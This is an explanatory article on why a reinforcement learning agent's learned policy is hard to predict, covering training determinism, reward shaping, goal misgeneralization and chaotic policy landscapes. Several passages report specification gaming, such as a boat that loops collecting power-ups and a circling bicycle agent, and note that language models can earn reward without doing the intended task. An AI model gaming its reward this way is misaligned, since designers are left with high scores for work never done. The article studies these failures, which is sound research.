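# Why the policy a reinforcement learning agent will learn is hard to know in advance, and how learned policies are verified

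## What is a policy, and what would it mean to know it in advance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play Atari games and Go, control robots, and improve the answers of language models.

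The designer chooses the reward, the environment and the algorithm, but training produces the policy. Before a training run, the designer usually cannot say which policy it will produce. How much this matters depends on what one wants to know about the policy, because "knowing the policy" can mean several different things.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Everything the agent acts on is the environment. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the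 controller, and use costs in place of rewards.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting keeps this sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

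A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A close relative, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, and there may be several. (In many real tasks the agent sees only part of the state. Two doors in a maze can look alike and call for different actions, so the policy has to work from the history of observations.)

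The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* (artint.info) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Six squares stand in three rows of two, with $s_0$ and $s_1$ at the bottom, $s_2$ and $s_3$ in the middle, and $s_4$ and $s_5$ at the top. The agent can go left, go right, step up carefully or step up riskily. Going left from $s_4$ gives a reward of 10 and returns the agent to $s_0$. Going left from $s_2$ takes the agent off a cliff, with a penalty of 100. Walking into a side wall and stepping up carefully each carry a penalty of 1. A risky step up has no penalty of its own, but the agent slips left one time in ten and right one time in ten. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts with only a list of the six states and four actions, and no information about what the actions do.

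Four actions in six states make $4^6 = 4{,}096$ deterministic policies. One obvious candidate steps up carefully twice, goes left, and repeats. Its rewards are −1, −1, and +10, so its return from $s_0$ satisfies $G = -1 - 0.9 + 8.1 + 0.729\,G$, which gives about 22.9. Solving the equations for all six squares shows that the best policy is a little less obvious and has a return of about 23.3. It takes the risky step everywhere on the way up except beside the cliff, where it steps carefully, a rule that no one wrote down but that follows from the problem's numbers.

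The same chapter has a slightly bigger game with 25 positions, a prize that appears in the corners, monsters that damage the agent and a station that repairs it. The game has 250 states and therefore $4^{250}$ deterministic policies, a number with 151 digits. Writing a good controller for it by hand is surprisingly difficult, according to artint.info, and learning one is difficult too. Visiting the repair station earns no reward. It helps only because a damaged agent loses 10 points at the next monster, and the algorithm has to learn that connection from rewards that arrive many steps apart.

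### How the two main families learn

When the transition probabilities and rewards are known and there are few states, dynamic programming computes an optimal policy directly. Reinforcement learning is used in other cases, and most of its methods fall into two families.

Value-based methods estimate how good actions are. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action. In state $s$ the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, and now and then a random one, since it cannot find out the consequences of an action it never tries. It receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$. The algorithm then moves the entry a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new evidence:

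$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Because the estimate for $s$ depends on the estimate for $s'$, the effect of a distant reward spreads backwards one step at a time. On the six squares, the 10 points first raise the entry for stepping left from $s_4$, on a later round the entry for stepping up from $s_2$, and after that the entry for stepping up from $s_0$. The policy is derived from the table by choosing the action with the largest entry in each row.

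Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy that depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$. The agent acts for a while under the current $\theta$. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which measures how much better things went than the value function predicted. Then it shifts $\theta$ so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. Too large a shift can ruin a policy that was doing well, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for large networks, limits the shift. It uses the ratio between the new and the old probability of an action, which *CVPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, writes as $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)$. With $\rho_t$ for that ratio and $c$ for the permitted range, often 0.2, PPO maximises the average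 of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.10 and the action went well. Increasing that probability improves the objective only up to 0.12, until the agent has gathered fresh experience under the new policy.

For many classes of policy, policy gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves. Q-learning may diverge once an approximation replaces its table of values (*Reinforcement Learning* covers both results). Neither result identifies which policy an agent will learn, and a problem can have a great many local optima.

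### What a neural network adds

A table is fine for 250 states and hopeless for the screen of an Atari game. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in its place: the state goes in, action values or action probabilities come out, and $\theta$ is now the network's weights. In deep Q-learning, the algorithm that Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took apart, the agent stores its last million or so transitions. The algorithm draws small random batches from that store and changes $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap

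$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2,$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights that keeps the target from moving at every update.

Each weight in a network affects the output for many states, whereas the entries in a table are independent of one another. Updating a network after one experience therefore also changes the actions in other states, including some the agent has never visited. This is why networks are used, since the agent could never visit every state. But it also makes the learned policy harder to predict, and guarantees from the tabular case do not automatically carry over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists assuming that they do among the standard pitfalls.

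A language model fits the same description. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the next token as the action, the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, and the model's predicted distribution over next tokens as the policy. The transition simply adds the chosen token to the end of the text. The set of states is enormous because it contains every text the model could be in the middle of.

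### Training as a function

All of this makes a training run a computation with inputs and an output. In symbols,

$$\pi = T(E, R, N, H, z),$$

where $E$ is the environment, $R$ the reward, $N$ the network (for a language model, with the weights it already has), $H$ the algorithm and its settings, and $z$ the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. If $T$ really is a function, the same inputs must give the same policy every time.

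Nagarajan and colleagues checked this for deep Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout. They listed everything in the program that varies from run to run: the initial weights, the exploratory actions, the batches drawn from memory, the environment's randomness, and arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU). They gave each random process its own seed and switched the GPU to deterministic arithmetic. Five runs of 20 million steps then produced identical learning curves, and the weights matched at every check.

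Next they let the GPU arithmetic vary again and kept every seed the same. The final scores of the five runs now had a relative standard deviation of 12.41%. The runs barely differed for tens of thousands of steps, until a tiny numerical difference changed which of two actions an agent chose. From then on the agents saw different things, which made the runs diverge further. The deterministic program also gave a different learning curve on a second machine with another GPU, operating system and library versions. So the hardware and software are inputs too.

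The trouble arises because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A GPU that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore get a different sum. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, the order often varies in training because parallel parts of the chip add their contributions as they finish. The model's developers rewrote the affected operations to keep the order fixed.

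Engineers have shown that training large models can be made exactly repeatable, with extra effort and some loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent reinforcement learning runs of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with identical curves, though text generation was about 34% slower on average. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a full training step in at most 1.18 times the standard time, with the sampled texts repeating bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", and on this evidence that seems right for training that happens inside a computer. It does not carry over to a robot that learns in a real room, because setting a random seed cannot make the room's conditions repeat exactly.

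Hardware aside, then, the inputs determine the policy. The policy is still "unknown in advance" in the sense that no known method for working it out from the inputs takes less computation than running the training. This describes present knowledge, and no theorem is given here to support it. There are also exceptions. For the six squares, a page of algebra gives the optimal policy, although a training run that stops early or explores too little may end with a different one.

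### What one might want to predict, and when

People who ask what a policy will do may want to know different things. Some want the average return, which is roughly how well the policy will score. Some want to know whether a precisely stated property holds, such as "never takes the risky step beside the cliff". Others want to know the action in every state, which is the policy itself.

The action in every state, together with the environment, determines the other two in principle, but the average return determines very little. An agent that starts at $s_0$ and takes the careful route never visits $s_1$, $s_3$ or $s_5$, so its return is 22.9 whatever it would do in those states. That leaves $4^3 = 64$ deterministic policies with the same return, and under some of them the agent would walk into the wall forever if it were placed in $s_1$. A property can also be easier to predict than the exact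 actions. The careful policy and the optimal one choose different first steps from $s_0$, but neither takes a risk beside the cliff, which one could have guessed from the penalty of 100.

The Breakout experiment shows a similar gap between average and individual results. Nagarajan and colleagues scored their agent from 100 different starting positions every 250,000 steps. The average score varied a fair amount, but the score from any single starting position varied far more, with sharp jumps from one evaluation to the next. They thought it unlikely that anyone could come close to reproducing those individual scores without a fully deterministic program. The experiment covers only one game and one fairly old algorithm, and averaging smooths any noisy series. Still, someone who can forecast a policy's mean score may be unable to predict its score from a particular position.

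How much can be known about a policy also depends on when the prediction is made. Before training, one has only the environment, the reward, the network, the settings and the seed. After training but before use, one also has the weights, so anyone can feed in a state and read off the action, test the policy on thousands of states, or try to prove that a property holds. If there are only 250 states, one can print the whole policy. With Atari screens or texts, it is easy to look up any one state but infeasible to look up all of them, so one can have the finished policy in a file and still not fully know what it does.

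A language model on a busy server can answer the same prompt differently depending on the load, because the server handles many requests together and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard system, and its answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A claim about the exact output of such a policy therefore has to specify the machine and the load as well as the weights.

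## Does the reward determine which policy is learned?

A designer uses the reward to express what the agent should achieve. The reward rules out most policies, but it usually leaves more than one that is equally good, and the agent does not always learn one of them.

### Counting the best policies on a small grid

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 4 by 4 grid and can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner, where the episode ends, and nothing anywhere else. The discount factor is 0.9, so an optimal policy follows a shortest path.

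Every shortest path consists of three moves right and three moves up in some order, so there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ shortest paths, each with a return of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. But a policy also has to give a move in every cell off its path. Only "right" is optimal in the three cells to the left of the goal, and only "up" is optimal in the three cells below it. In each of the other 9 cells, "right" and "up" are both optimal because either brings the agent one step closer to the goal. These 9 choices are independent, so there are $2^9 = 512$ optimal deterministic policies. That is about one in two million of the grid's $4^{15}$ (about a billion) deterministic policies, but the reward doesn't determine which of the 512 the agent will learn.

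Now suppose that entering the cell diagonally next to the start carries a penalty of 0.001. The cells directly above and to the right of the start each had two good moves, but one of them led into the penalized cell, so each now has only one. The other seven cells still have two, which leaves $2^7 = 128$ optimal policies and 8 of the 20 paths, as would a penalty of 0.000001.

A designer can even choose rewards that break every tie between policies. If each upward move carries a penalty of 0.001 (and the penalized cell is removed), discounting makes it better to take the penalty later, so the only optimal policy is to go right as far as the wall, then up. But in the cell diagonally below the goal, the better move is worth only 0.0001 more than the other, and a learner whose estimates are off by more than that can easily pick the wrong one.

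### Changing the reward and keeping the optimum

Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

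Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For every move from $s$ to $s'$, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The optimal policies are then exactly the ones that were optimal before. To see why, add up the extra rewards from the starting state $s_0$ onwards:

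$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. (If episodes end, the final state needs a potential of 0.) The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

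If the cell diagonally next to the start of the grid has a potential of −0.001 and every other cell has a potential of 0, entering that cell reduces the reward by 0.0009. Leaving it one step later adds 0.001, which is worth 0.0009 after discounting. The two changes cancel, so all 512 policies are still optimal. The plain penalty of 0.001 reduced the number of optimal policies to 128 because no later reward offset it.

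Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may make the optimal policy for the new reward suboptimal for the old one. In a particular environment, other changes can be harmless. For example, a penalty for walking into the wall does not have the potential form, but it does not affect the 512 policies because none walks into the wall. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

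The theorem is about optimal policies, and a training run that stops after a fixed number of steps may not have found one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the starting Q-values. It compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$ in its Q-value table. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts at every update, and under the usual rules for choosing actions the two learners behave identically.

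Starting values strongly affect how long a learner takes to reach the goal for the first time. Wiewiora points out that if they are too low, this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high starting values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. On the grid, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the goal. Once the agent has tried each move in a cell, the table already gives higher values to the moves that lead closer. If the sign of $\Phi$ is reversed, the table at first gives higher values to the moves that lead away. Both versions have the same 512 optimal policies, but a short run with the second may never reach the goal. In the experiments of Ng, Harada and Russell, well-chosen potentials based on distance or on subgoals reduced learning time substantially.

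### States the agent never visits

The 512 policies are optimal from every cell. If the agent always starts in the corner, however, its moves in cells it never enters do not affect its return, as on the six squares. Each of the 20 shortest paths misses 9 cells, and the policy can choose any of the four moves in each of them, so $20 \times 4^9$, or about 5.2 million, deterministic policies get the best possible return from the corner. Exploration occasionally takes the agent into some of these cells, but in a large environment most states stay unvisited.

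A neural network still produces an action in those states. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, explains that many different environments can match a limited set of training levels and differ on new ones. In one of the article's examples, an agent trained to solve mazes may walk into a wall in a new maze. The picture it receives doesn't change, so the policy repeats the same action and the agent stays stuck.

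In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. They called this goal misgeneralization. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and means a reward function that the agent appears to be maximising.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same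 reward on every training level, so the reward could not have determined which one the agent learned.

To check what the agent had learned, the researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it kept going right and passed through. Yet its value network, which predicts the return during training, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so even someone who had inspected that network would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

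Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with them spread over only the last fifth. A designer who knows which two goals to distinguish can therefore do so with a small change to the training levels, but it is hard to know this beforehand.

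Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so it can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. When 100 agents that differed only in their random seed had to choose between a green line and the yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem. The apparent preference for shape among those that chose the line seems to come largely from which channel they had arbitrarily learned to use. The channel doesn't fully account for the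 agents' choices, and some agents fitted no simple explanation.

### Predicting the goal: work from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal when too few training levels distinguish that goal from the true one. Call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return there under the true goal. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a policy with the wrong goal earns nothing on the distinguishing levels but the best return on all the others, it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. In practice, training only gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy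 with the wrong goal can meet that standard. If a share $\beta$ of the levels it later meets are distinguishing, its average return there can fall more than $\beta C$ short of the best. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

In the experiments, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in roughly 10% of the mazes. In a similar game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be elsewhere in 1% of the mazes. The 2% that Langosco found for CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to all environments.

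The proposed remedy is to train on the levels with the highest regret. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the return the policy gets there. If a policy ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret and turn up more often in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the levels. Their strongest method, which could edit mazes and was given the exact best return for each, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of rare levels they tried. When the best return was estimated from experience instead, the method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The method also needs a reward that is correct on the rare levels, which a designer may not be able to check.

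Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict agents' goals from their training history. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one goal and some on two goals in succession. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, for 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were consistent. A single score per object, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, gave the correct preferred object for 89.73% of the rest. The researchers fitted these scores to choices they had already observed, so the figure does not measure how well they could predict an agent's choices from its training history.

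The forecasting method treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified example where that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn, an agent trained on a red cross ends with red at 2 and cross at 2. If its next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 2 of the 4, and the missing 2 are split evenly, so red rises to 3 and ring only to 1. An agent trained only on the red ring would end with 2 for each. In the real agents too, values from the first stage persisted, repeated features grew stronger, and an already valued feature held back the learning of a new one.

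The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect another. It has 57 fitted numbers, which are shared by all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. I think this is limited evidence that behaviour outside training can be forecast. But the forecast depended on having already trained many similar agents, all with the same kind of network and the same algorithm, and with one seed per agent. Shape also mattered more than colour for these agents, although results from Langosco's maze had suggested the opposite.

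### When the best policy is not the one intended

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what its designer wanted. Specification gaming occurs when an agent earns a high return from such a reward in a way the designer did not foresee.

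Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a boat racing example from OpenAI. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the reward gave points for hitting checkpoints and collecting speed-boosting power-ups. Collecting power-ups over and over earned more points than finishing. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because finishing the race was not the best policy under that reward. Even a designer who knew the agent would learn an optimal policy would have been surprised by the result. The same can happen when a language model can earn its reward more easily than it can do the intended task.

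Langosco and colleagues point out that a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the training reward in the new situation, while an agent that games its reward scores well. Someone who keeps measuring the reward after training can therefore notice the CoinRun failure, but not the boat's, because the boat's score is high.

### Could the designer compute the optimal policy first?

Designers might have predicted some of these surprises, such as the bicycle's circling, by calculating which behaviour the reward favoured. In Klassen's simplified version of the bicycle task, each step gives a reward of −1, and each step towards the goal adds 3. A step forward and a step back therefore give a net reward of 1, which the agent can collect forever, whereas reaching the goal gives 100 only once. The blog post *You should not treat RL as a black box* describes a designer who wondered for weeks why her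 agent would not skip treasure chests "if necessary". According to the post, she had never worked out when skipping one would be optimal.

Dynamic programming computes the optimum for small, known environments such as the 4 by 4 grid. Some larger problems also have a structure that allows exact answers. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a graph algorithm to find the exact best return in each of their mazes. With an accurate simulator, a planner can search ahead from the current state without any training. Irpan cites results in which standard tree search, using the Atari emulator as its model, easily outscored a trained deep Q-network. Such a planner finds good actions for the current state, but not a complete optimal policy. Both exact computation and planning require an accurate model of the environment.

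A designer who knows the optimum also cannot predict from it what the learner will do. There may be 512 optimal policies, and which one an algorithm learns depends on more than the reward. The learned policy may also not be optimal at all. In the cheese mazes, the best return was known exactly, but ordinary training still produced mice that ran to the empty corner.

Poor exploration can have the same effect even when the reward is sound and the test situations match the training ones. Irpan describes a run in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for moving forward quickly, learned to push itself along on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a flip earned a little more, and by then moving along on its back was easier to learn than getting up to run. In another failed run, a two-segment arm was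 supposed to reach for a target. The policy's random initial weights happened to drive the joints at close to full force, so the arm began to spin. It kept spinning because stopping would have taken several exploratory steps in a row, which never happened.

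## Why do repeated training runs with the same reward end in different policies?

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data, whereas a program that learns to recognise photographs usually works from a fixed collection. The agent's current policy determines which states it reaches and which actions it tries. The learning algorithm turns those experiences into a new policy, which the agent then uses to gather the next batch. A chance event early in a run can therefore affect everything the agent sees afterwards.

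### An early accident can become permanent

Suppose a learner can pull one of two arms on a slot machine. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5. The learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the one that paid more, tossing a coin if they tied. On the first two pulls, A pays more with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and B pays more with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. They tie the other half of the time, and the coin picks B in half of those ties. The learner therefore ends on the worse arm in 0.20 + 0.25 = 45% of runs.

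We can calculate this percentage before the first pull. Of 1,000 runs, about 450 will end on B, and almost certainly between 400 and 500. But we can't use the calculation to predict which arm the next run will end on.

Further learning may not correct the mistake. Suppose the learner keeps a running average of each arm's payments and always pulls the arm with the higher average. If A pays 0 on its first pull and B pays 1, A's average is 0 and B's average can never fall to 0. The learner therefore never pulls A again, even if it pulls B a million times and estimates B's payment rate very precisely. If the learner saw a payment from both arms at every step, the averages would approach 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and it would switch to A. More exploration at the start also makes the mistake less likely. The learner ends on B in about a third of runs if it pulls each arm 10 times before choosing,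 and in about 8% if it pulls each 100 times.

An agent that uses a neural network collects its first data while the network's weights are still random. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied the paths such agents take in a simple environment where each action moves them a short distance. An untrained network tends to give similar actions in neighbouring states, so the agent at first moves in a nearly straight line, in a direction that depends on its random weights. If it always starts from the same place, it sees much the same path every time. When Adamczyk added a barrier with a narrow gap, agents with a fixed untrained network often missed the gap, while agents that drew a new random network at every step wandered and slowly got through. This is a toy model of behaviour before training, so it can't show how long the initial differences last, though with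 Irpan's spinning arm they lasted for the whole run.

Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. They used group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers contain the same wrong decision, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose a model makes the right decision 5% of the time and the algorithm samples eight answers. Then $0.95^8$, or about 66%, of the groups contain no right decision. Chance determines whether a run samples a right decision early on, and the model becomes more likely to make right decisions only after it has sampled one.

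Some algorithms are designed to make the training data change more slowly. In *Simplifying Deep Reinforcement Learning via Self-Supervision*, Zha, Lai and colleagues (2021) store the agent's highest-scoring episodes and train the policy to imitate them. Because a new episode enters the store only if it scores well, the training data change little from one update to the next. Zha, Lai and colleagues report almost steady improvement during training. But the agent can only imitate episodes it has happened to find, so two runs that improve steadily could still end in different policies.

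### A shared network can settle on the worse action

Value-based methods have another source of variation because they learn estimates from other estimates. This can go wrong even when the model has only one weight.

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 1, action $b$ always gives a reward of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted return is 10 for always choosing $a$ and 20 for always choosing $b$. Q-learning with a table of Q-values and occasional random actions learns that $b$ is better, whatever the starting values.

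If we replace the table with a network that has one weight, $w$, and set $Q(a) = w$ and $Q(b) = -w$, the agent chooses $a$ when $w$ is positive and $b$ when it is negative. If $w$ starts slightly above 0, the agent chooses $a$, and the algorithm moves $w$ towards the target $1 + 0.9w$. This target is higher than $w$ as long as $w$ is below 10, so $w$ climbs to 10 and stays there. The estimate for $a$ is then correct. The estimate for $b$ is −10, which is badly wrong, but it is never corrected because the agent never tries $b$. If $w$ starts slightly below 0, the agent chooses $b$ and $w$ falls to −20, so the policy the agent learns depends on the sign of the random starting value of $w$.

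Occasional random actions do not solve the problem here. If the agent picks one action in ten at random, the average update still pulls $w$ towards one of two values, about 4.5 or about −9.7, depending on where $w$ started.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the result again. Action $a$ now gives a reward of −2 and $b$ gives −1, so $b$ is still better. While $w$ is positive, the agent chooses $a$, and the low reward lowers $w$ until it is negative. The agent then switches to $b$, but its estimate for $b$ is also too high, and correcting it raises $w$ again. The preferred action keeps switching for as long as training continues, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

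A real network has enough weights to store two separate numbers, but its states share weights, so an update in one state can shift the estimates that serve as targets in others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that rescaling the reward can have a large effect. They multiplied the rewards by a constant, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and trained agents with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns a Q-network alongside the policy. On HalfCheetah, agents could fail to learn when the constant was below 0.01, but the effects were inconsistent across tasks. They mention the value network's moving target as a possible factor, but the experiment does not isolate it.

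### When small differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them

The agent's environment can also amplify small differences. This affects training, which can be pictured as climbing a landscape where each location is a setting of the policy's weights and the height is the return. Policy gradient methods climb by estimating the landscape's slope. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, showed that in some environments the landscape can be so jagged that it has no slope to estimate.

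Their condition compares two rates. Suppose two copies of an agent follow the same policy from starting states a tiny distance $\delta$ apart. After $t$ steps, the distance between them is roughly $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. A positive $\lambda$ means that small differences grow exponentially, which is typical of chaotic systems. Discounting multiplies the importance of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so that step contributes about

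$$\delta\, e^{(\lambda + \log\gamma)\,t}$$

to the difference between the two returns. If $\lambda$ is less than $-\log\gamma$, these contributions shrink over time, and the total is proportional to $\delta$. A small change then has a small effect.

If $\lambda$ is greater than $-\log\gamma$, the contributions grow. They can't grow forever, because the states lie within a bounded region. The two copies are as far apart as they can get after about $T = \log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. By then the discount has fallen to

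$$\gamma^T = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda} < 1,$$

so the returns can differ by as much as a constant times $\delta^\alpha$. For small $\delta$, this is far larger than $\delta$. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for small changes in the policy's weights.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the condition holds if small differences double at least once every 69 steps. With a factor of 0.9, they would have to double about every 6.6 steps. Giving more weight to the distant future therefore makes a rough landscape more likely.

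One of the paper's examples can be worked out with numbers. The state is a number between −1 and 1, the policy doubles it at every step until it reaches the limit, and the penalty at each step is the distance from 0. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts at exactly 0 stays there and receives no penalty. An agent that starts one millionth away reaches the limit after 20 steps, and its total discounted penalty is about 1.4. For an agent that starts one billionth away, the total is about 0.5. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller therefore reduces the total penalty only by a factor of about three.

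The theorem sets an upper limit on how rough the landscape can be, and the example shows that a landscape can reach this limit. However, $\lambda > -\log\gamma$ does not guarantee roughness. If every state and action has the same cost, the landscape is flat even when the dynamics are chaotic. Researchers therefore have to measure how rough a given landscape is.

Wang and colleagues first plotted the total cost of a policy with one parameter, $\theta$, that controls the logistic map, $s_{t+1} = \theta s_t(1 - s_t)$, a standard example of chaos. The curve for $\theta$ between 3.3 and 3.9 became more jagged as they raised the discount factor, and it fluctuated sharply even within a very small interval.

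They then tested three simulated machines with small neural networks as policies. They added random noise of various sizes to the weights of a randomly chosen policy and measured how much the return varied. On a smooth landscape, halving the noise cuts the variance to a quarter, which gives a line of slope 2 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope for a single pendulum was 1.98. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic motion, gave an estimate of 0.43 for $\alpha$. At that value, making a change in the weights 1,000 times smaller may make its effect on the return only about 20 times smaller. The hopper, a one-legged robot, also had a slope far below 2. These measurements used a discount factor of 0.9. Lowering it to 0.8 made the hopper's curve almost straight, and raising it to 0.99 made the curve much rougher.

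Strictly, "fractal" applies only to returns summed over infinitely many steps. Wang and colleagues point out that the landscape is smooth when the number of steps is finite and the dynamics are smooth, and their own plots use returns summed over 1,000 steps. The landscape then has a slope, but the slope may describe it only over distances too small to be useful to a learning algorithm.

### How random actions smooth the landscape

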